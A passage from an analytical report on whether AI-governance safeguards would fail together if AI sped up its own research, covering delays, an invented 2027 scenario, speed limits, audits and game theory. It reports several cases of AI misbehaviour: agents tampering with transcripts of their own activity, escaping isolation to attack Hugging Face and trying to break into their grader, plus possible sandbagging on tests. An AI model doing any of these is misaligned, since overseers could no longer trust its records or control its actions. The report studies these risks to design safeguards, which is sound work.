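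With twelve months' warning, each of the four safeguards becomes late at a speed-up somewhere between 2 and 3.4. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is 1.9, but METR would not be surprised by 3.

Each of these delays comes from a single case, and both the regulator's delay and the threshold's include METR's study of Anthropic. Checks can also be quicker than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. At ten times the old pace, 21 months of progress would still happen in those 64 days.

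### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several protections meant to back each other up. In 2011, for example, one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it matters whether protections fail independently. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same conditions, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the ten add nothing.

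The four safeguards against dangerous AI probably fall between these extremes. If each fails 20% of the time and the failures are independent, all four fail together in 0.2^4 = 0.16% of cases, or one in 625.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a jump, and that during a jump each safeguard fails 90% of the time. To keep the overall failure rate at 20%, each safeguard must fail about 12.2% of the time when there is no jump. The chance that all four fail is then:

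0.1 × 0.9^4 + 0.9 × 0.122^4 = 0.0656 + 0.0002 = 0.0658

The safeguards fail together in about 6.6% of cases, or one in 15, which is about 41 times the rate for independent failures. Testing each safeguard separately would show the same 20% failure rate whether or not the failures were independent. The difference appears only in how often the safeguards fail together, and nearly all of those joint failures happen during a jump.

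In the same calculation, learning that a threshold has failed raises the chance that a jump is under way from 10% to 45%, and the chance that the regulator also fails from 20% to 47%. A government that learned a threshold had failed would therefore have good reason to recheck its other safeguards immediately, even if they seemed to be working.

Adding more safeguards with the same weakness helps very little. A fifth one would lower the chance of total failure from 6.6% to 5.9%, while a fifth one that a jump did not affect would lower it to 1.3%.

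Giving the safeguards to different people does not guarantee that they will fail independently either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program separately, and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), and the 48 versions the agents wrote also shared many failures. The paper also reports that the errors of different models become more alike as the models get better. A company and a regulator that both used leading models to speed up their checks might therefore overlook the same flaws.

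*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, tries to avoid this by spreading its protections across different mechanisms, models and organisations. The four safeguards already involve different organisations and very different mechanisms, but they overlap more in the information they use.

### Shared information

All four safeguards depend on knowing how quickly better software reduces the compute needed for a given ability. Developers need this to judge how close they are to a threshold, negotiators to set a cap that will last, analysts to work out what a rival could train, and regulators to decide whether a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP still covers the most dangerous models.

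AI companies hold the best data on the pace of their own research. Chan and colleagues want governments to make them report their efficiency gains, the share of their research that AI produces, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Until companies have to report such figures, a developer that underestimates its own pace will mislead everyone who depends on its estimate.

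Publishing the data could add to the danger. KSL quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that the redacted details could give other developers "a road map" for going faster. If he is right, publishing them would help outsiders respond but leave them less time to do so. Giving officials confidential access would avoid most of this problem.

A regulator with access to the same files could easily make the same mistake. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

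Several safeguards depend on METR. It reviews Anthropic's risk reports, assessed agents at four companies and helped investigate the July attack. It also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and belongs to California's cybersecurity task force. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. The quality of its work is a good reason to rely on it, but as a small nonprofit it can do only a limited number of long studies at once, and an error in one could mislead officials in several places.

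Automated research could also corrupt the records of AI activity that a company's safety staff, an outside reviewer and a treaty inspector would all start from. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord adds that recursive self-improvement could let a single misaligned system deliberately corrupt every later one.

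### How one late safeguard delays another

A failure in one safeguard can also delay the next. California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but a protection that depends on a threshold is not required until the developer finds that it has crossed that threshold. Similarly, if Anthropic wrongly thinks that a competitor is close behind, it may carry on when it could safely have stopped.

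When each safeguard waits for the one before it, their delays add up. If a regulator waited for a review like METR's, which came 113 days after the models it covered, and then spent twelve weeks establishing the facts for itself, it would need 197 days, or about six and a half months. At Anthropic's estimated speed-up of 1.9, which the company may already have reached, a twelve-month warning lasts 6.3 months, so the regulator would be slightly late. If two governments waited for the regulator before starting six months of talks, the whole process would take more than a year, which is too long even without the speed-up.

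Officials could avoid much of this by working in parallel and accepting the reviewer's findings. But a government that acts before the facts are clear is more likely to stop harmless research.

### Six months in 2027

The following sequence is invented. On 1 January 2027, a developer puts a new model to work on its own research. The developer's progress runs at twice the old pace in January, then at 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 times the old pace from February to June. At the start, a dangerous hacking ability is twelve months away at the old pace. Two governments have also agreed to cap training runs, which is the least realistic assumption here. The cap is a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs at the start, and that requirement falls by two-thirds each year at the old pace.

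| Date in 2027 | What happens | Old-pace progress since 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The developer publishes a risk report on its models up to mid-January and estimates a speed-up of about two | 3.5 months |
| 31 March | It sends California a quarterly summary, which still relies on tests from January | 9 months |
| 15 April | An internal model gains the hacking ability, while public scores barely move | 12 months |
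| 1 May | New tests reveal the ability, and staff start to argue about whether the model has crossed the threshold | 15 months |
| 15 May | Outside reviewers begin a twelve-week study | 19 months |
| 7 June | Software progress overtakes the treaty cap | 25 months |
| 30 June | The developer releases a model, and rivals see how far ahead it is | 33 months |

The developer reports on time throughout. Its February estimate is correct for the models it covers, but by the time California receives the summary on 31 March, progress is four times as fast as before. The treaty negotiators planned for threefold yearly gains and have no reason to meet before June. A rival country has only the public scores, which suggest its position is stable. If it has kept to the old pace, it has made six months of progress by 30 June, and the developer's lead has grown by 27 months.

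The tests on 1 May come sixteen days after the ability appears. If the necessary protections take three months to build, they will be ready in August, at about the same time as the reviewers' report. If progress stays at ten times the old pace, the developer will by then have made as much progress since January as it would have made in almost four years at the old pace. The rival government also learns of the gap when it has little time to find out whether the developer is about to use it.

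If the developer had stayed at twice the old pace, the hacking ability would have arrived on 30 June. The tests on 1 May would probably have found early signs of it two months ahead, and the treaty cap would have lasted until early 2028.

The hypothetical acceleration is also very fast. Chan and colleagues' illustration reaches a tenfold pace about 17 months after full automation, so reaching it in six months would require something like the sudden burst of labour in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

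### What could keep the safeguards from failing together

A moderate acceleration may defeat one safeguard but not the others. At 2.5 times the old pace, a twelve-month warning lasts 4.8 months. In the table of delays, the treaty cap would then come more than a month too late, while the regulator, the threshold and the estimate of who is ahead would still be in time. A new law would come far too late, though existing laws would already be in force.

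Some protections do not need anyone to react. If a company has already made its model weights very hard to steal, they stay hard to steal during the first weeks of a jump. Inspectors who count chips from factory records will still get the right number no matter how fast software improves, although it will be harder to infer from that number what the chips can do.

Dung and Mai find a similar difference among seven methods for making AI systems behave safely. They judge that extreme or sudden gains in ability could defeat at least four of them. One of these trains a strong model on feedback from a weaker one, which might no longer be able to judge its successor after a big enough jump. In their analysis, two others would still work. One is representation engineering, which finds and changes the internal patterns that drive a model's behaviour and should work at any speed of progress. They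 call their analysis exploratory, and it covers training methods, not laws or treaties.

Dangers may also arrive at different speeds. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI may have to wait for scientific experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. A jump in hacking ability could arrive within weeks, while a new weapon that needed a factory might take years, so a regulator could be too slow to stop the hacking but still stop the weapon.

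A visible jump might also make people act faster. After the hacking incidents of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for leading companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Earlier that year, Anthropic had invited METR in because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to McCandlish's statement in Chan and Huamani's report. McCandlish also promised new safety measures within weeks of METR's findings.

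Even if alarm halved every delay, a tenfold jump would defeat all four safeguards, because they would become late at speed-ups between 4 and 6.8 instead of between 2 and 3.4. The reaction to the July attack is also an optimistic guide to how fast people would act, because the attack had an identifiable victim, and faster research may not.

The chance that all four safeguards fail depends heavily on the assumptions, even though each safeguard fails 20% of the time overall in every row below.

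| Assumption | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.16% |
| 10% chance of a jump, in which each fails 90% of the time | 6.6% |
| 20% chance of such a jump | 13% |
| 2% chance of such a jump | 1.4% |
| 10% chance of a jump, which leaves one safeguard unaffected | 1.5% |
| 10% chance of a jump, in which each fails only 50% of the time | 0.7% |

Forecasters disagree widely about the chance of a jump. Ege Erdil's estimate of a 10–20% chance of a software explosion within three years covers the second and third rows of the table. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50% is too high to fit the table. If a jump were that likely and each safeguard failed in 90% of jumps, each would fail at least 45% of the time overall, and all four would fail together in about a third of cases.

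The result is even more sensitive to the probability that a safeguard fails during a jump, which the calculation raises to the fourth power. Lowering that probability from 90% to 50% cuts the chance of total failure more than ninefold, while making the jump five times less likely cuts it less than fivefold. The calculation treats the safeguards as independent once a jump has begun. If the information they share made all four fail together in 90% of jumps, the chance of total failure would be 9%, not 6.6%.

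Nobody has measured the 90% figure. The events of 2026 are evidence about it only at about twice the old pace, for one threshold at one company. The delay there probably did little harm because the risk from the models was low.

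## Safeguards meant to work at high speed

If AI progress became ten times faster, twelve months of warning would shrink to about five weeks. A safeguard would then have to work within that time, or take effect automatically, without anyone having to notice the acceleration first. Researchers and company leaders have proposed both kinds since September 2026.

### Speed limits

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may rise within a given period. For example, a limit of 7.5 points on a capability index every six months would match the old pace of 15 points a year. A developer advancing at ten times that pace would reach the limit in 18 days and have to wait for the rest of the six months. Officials would not need to pass a new law or prove that AI had caused the acceleration.

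However, a developer learns a model's score only after training it, so one run could overshoot the limit. Claude Mythos Preview came two months after the previous model but represented about six months of progress. Companies would also have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, whereas now they tune them to do well. The limit would therefore need outside testers and a rule for what happens to a model that overshoots.

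*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself for models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety work.

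A waiting period sets a minimum length for each turn of the feedback loop. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and developing the next one takes 30 days.

| Waiting period | Length of one turn | Turns completed in a year | Research speed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 12 | 130 times the starting speed |
| 14 days | 44 days | 8 | 26 times |
| 60 days | 90 days | 4 | 5 times |
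| 90 days | 120 days | 3 | 3.4 times |

The wait has more effect as the rest of the loop gets shorter. A 90-day wait makes a 180-day turn 1.5 times as long and a 30-day turn four times as long.

A waiting period does not slow research that uses older models. If research were already running at ten times the old pace when the law took effect, 90 days would still bring as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. A company could also train an older model further, or make it run on less computing power and use more copies. The law would have to define when such a model counts as new.

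### Powers agreed in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans in advance. Such plans, together with agreed ways to pause research workloads in data centres, could save most of a regulator's response time. If the law let the regulator order a temporary pause as soon as a company reported a problem, and investigate afterwards, its estimated delay would fall from about three and a half months to 24 days. With AI research moving at ten times the old pace, the order would come 12 days before the danger, if the data-centre operator could carry it out quickly.

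Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a narrower trigger. Developers would pause when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities and resume only once they meet safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. This would keep companies from gaining an advantage when a rival's model fails, though the tests would still have to keep up with the models.

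Governments could abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let officials slow research at every company except a favoured one. If research were moving at ten times the old pace, a company that kept working through its rivals' six-week pause would gain about 14 months of progress at the old pace. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan offers no way to keep the regulators in check and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by applying the same trigger to every developer and making each pause expire unless a court extended it.

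Some preparations don't require anyone to make a decision during an emergency. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to run automated research on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. This works only if the isolation holds. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to be isolated, but they obtained internet access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

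In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training methods as well as finished models. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside the staff. Anthropic committed to the plan, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

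Evaluators who already know a company's data could notice an acceleration much sooner than a team that has to negotiate access first, but they would still need time to study each model. A study as long as METR's 12 weeks at Anthropic would just fit within a 90-day waiting period before the new model joined the research, but not within Anthropic's 14-day wait.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds that evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits and risk reports have enough consequences. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. Under a voluntary arrangement, evaluators can report a problem but cannot stop a training run. Amodei now wants governments to have the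 authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams.

Anthropic has also slowed its own work by delaying pretraining, the main training run, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

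During a jump, an effective pause would have to cover research as well as pretraining, because delaying pretraining alone would slow progress much less than it would at a normal pace. When the compute needed for a given ability halves every 4.5 months, six weeks of research makes training about a quarter more efficient. At ten times that pace, six weeks would make it about eight times more efficient, so the delayed run could produce a far better model than the run originally planned.

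Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who backed Amodei's call, thinks research itself is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse by customers, but it would not weaken the feedback loop.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Governments could require one before a company starts a large training run. Amodei's legislative plan moves in this direction by requiring risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally.

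If a company needs an approved safety case before it can continue development, it has to wait until reviewers are satisfied. Under a capability threshold, it can continue while people argue about whether it has crossed the threshold. Development cannot get ahead of a safety case requirement, but faster progress would put more pressure on reviewers. A company that wanted to start a large training run every month would need a new case every month, and might have AI write it faster than people could check it.

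Before a run, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so it is hard to decide what a safety case must show. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Conitzer describes this problem arising at an October 2026 event organised by the nonprofit FAR.AI, where a working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Its suggestions ranged from reducing cybersecurity weaknesses to understanding how to align much more advanced AI, and even ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

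Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so widely because people imagined different outcomes. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI that still worked mainly on computers. Others imagined AI that built factories and robots, or AI that understood the world in ways humans could not comprehend. Evidence that a model could not break into computer systems would be relevant to the first outcome but much less so to the last.

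According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case showing that control measures would make a powerful, possibly misaligned AI safe to use. Requiring one could amount to a ban on the most dangerous training runs, or it could become a formality if reviewers accepted much weaker arguments.

### Audits of human understanding

People cannot judge a safety case, or a pause, if they no longer understand the research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield therefore propose comprehension audits. An auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, studies the records, and calls the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. They must explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and how it can fail, without using AI to generate the answers. At least one person must understand each important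 part, though nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

If the team fails, the company must stop using or releasing anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything.

The number of audits needed depends on how much of the work is poorly understood. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. These numbers would stay the same if the company produced ten times as much work, which makes sampling suitable for fast research. But to keep checking after the same amount of progress, auditors would have to do the 17 audits every nine days instead of every three months.

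The audits could also slow research directly. If every important piece of work needs a person who understands it, a company cannot do research ten times as fast unless its people learn to understand ten times as much. People who fear a jump would see this limit as an advantage, but it also gives the company a reason to weaken the standard.

There is some evidence that people are reviewing work less closely. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in spring 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier rate for code with no detected AI use and 36% for code with it. Comments are an imperfect measure, since cleaner code may need fewer of them, and open-source projects differ from frontier companies. But Daniel Selsam, a researcher at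 OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a frontier company, and the grading rules are untested. Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that can end their access. Mandatory audits by an auditor the company did not choose would reduce that problem.

### Safety research at the same speed

If AI made both safety research and capabilities research ten times faster, the balance between them might not change. Chan and colleagues cite April 2026 work by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety problem than human experts had. The problem was weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Researchers can usually score such work by holding back the correct answers and checking how well the stronger model does.

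Other safety problems have no such score, and people may have to judge the results. Safety research could therefore speed up a great deal and still fall behind capabilities research. For example, if AI does 95% of capabilities research and 80% of safety research, 50 times as fast as people in each case, then with a fixed mix of tasks, capabilities research becomes 14.5 times as fast and safety research only 4.6 times as fast.

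Automated researchers also work on the failures people have told them to look for. Suppose a model can go wrong in 100 ways and developers have tests for 60. If automated researchers eliminate 95% of those 60, 43 remain, including 40 that nobody is testing for. Doing the same work ten times faster would not find those 40. Conitzer points out that leading models have recently failed in ways he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. For example, some reasoning models reasoned their way around their safety training after further training on harmless material.

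An AI system may also learn to pass the test without solving the problem. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the system that graded them. An automated safety researcher that did the same could report success while the model remained unsafe.

Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research almost a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all later alignment work, building that AI is the last alignment work they do, and it has to succeed without further correction. He thinks some automated help is better than none, but would not rely on it to make recursive self-improvement safe. Amodei instead wants people to use extra time to study current models before much stronger ones arrive, and thinks one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

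### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI could also delay its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delaying AI by six months could delay such cures by about as long, or by less if clinical trials, rather than AI, set the pace of medicine. If a limit held progress during a jump to twice the old pace, each year would still bring two years of progress at the old pace.

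Others think a speed limit is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he fears authoritarian states would develop the technology first.

### When a rival faces the same choice

Conitzer uses game theory to ask when two companies or countries would both start recursive self-improvement. Each side that starts gains a benefit of 1, and the first project does expected damage r to both sides. In one version of the model, a second project adds another r of damage. In the other, it adds none, because the technology turns out to be either safe or disastrous whoever uses it.

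| Damage from one project (r) | Does a second project add damage? | Payoff if only one starts (starter, other) | Payoff if both start | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 3/4, −1/4 | 1/2 each | Start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2 each | Start, though both would prefer that neither did |
| 3/2 | Yes | −1/2, −3/2 | −2 each | Do not start |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2 each | Do whatever the rival does |

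If neither side starts, both get 0. The second row is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by starting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. A promise to hold back would not be enough there. Starting gains each side a quarter of the project's benefit compared with holding back, so an expected penalty larger than that would change the choice. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to exceed half the benefit.

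The last row is a Stag Hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, because the whole house could burn anyway. Reliable evidence that the rival had not started could be enough to keep both from starting, even without a penalty for doing so. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions.

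The model leaves out any harm from a rival's project beyond the shared risk, but a country might also fear domination. In the third row, if starting its own project protected that country from a loss greater than 1/2, it would do better to start once its rival had.

The faster AI research accelerates, the larger the advantage a developer can gain by ignoring a safeguard that others follow. In the waiting-period example, a rival that began half a year later but never waited would, by the end of the year, be researching about 11 times as fast as at the start, while a leader that observed the 90-day wait would have reached only 3.4 times. Amodei estimates, in Freedom Bunker's report, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic was delaying its next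 one.

Amodei proposes combining pacing with restrictions on advanced chips for China and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators work, although he says some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal. Anthropic has separately suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company says the mechanism would work only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show they were complying.
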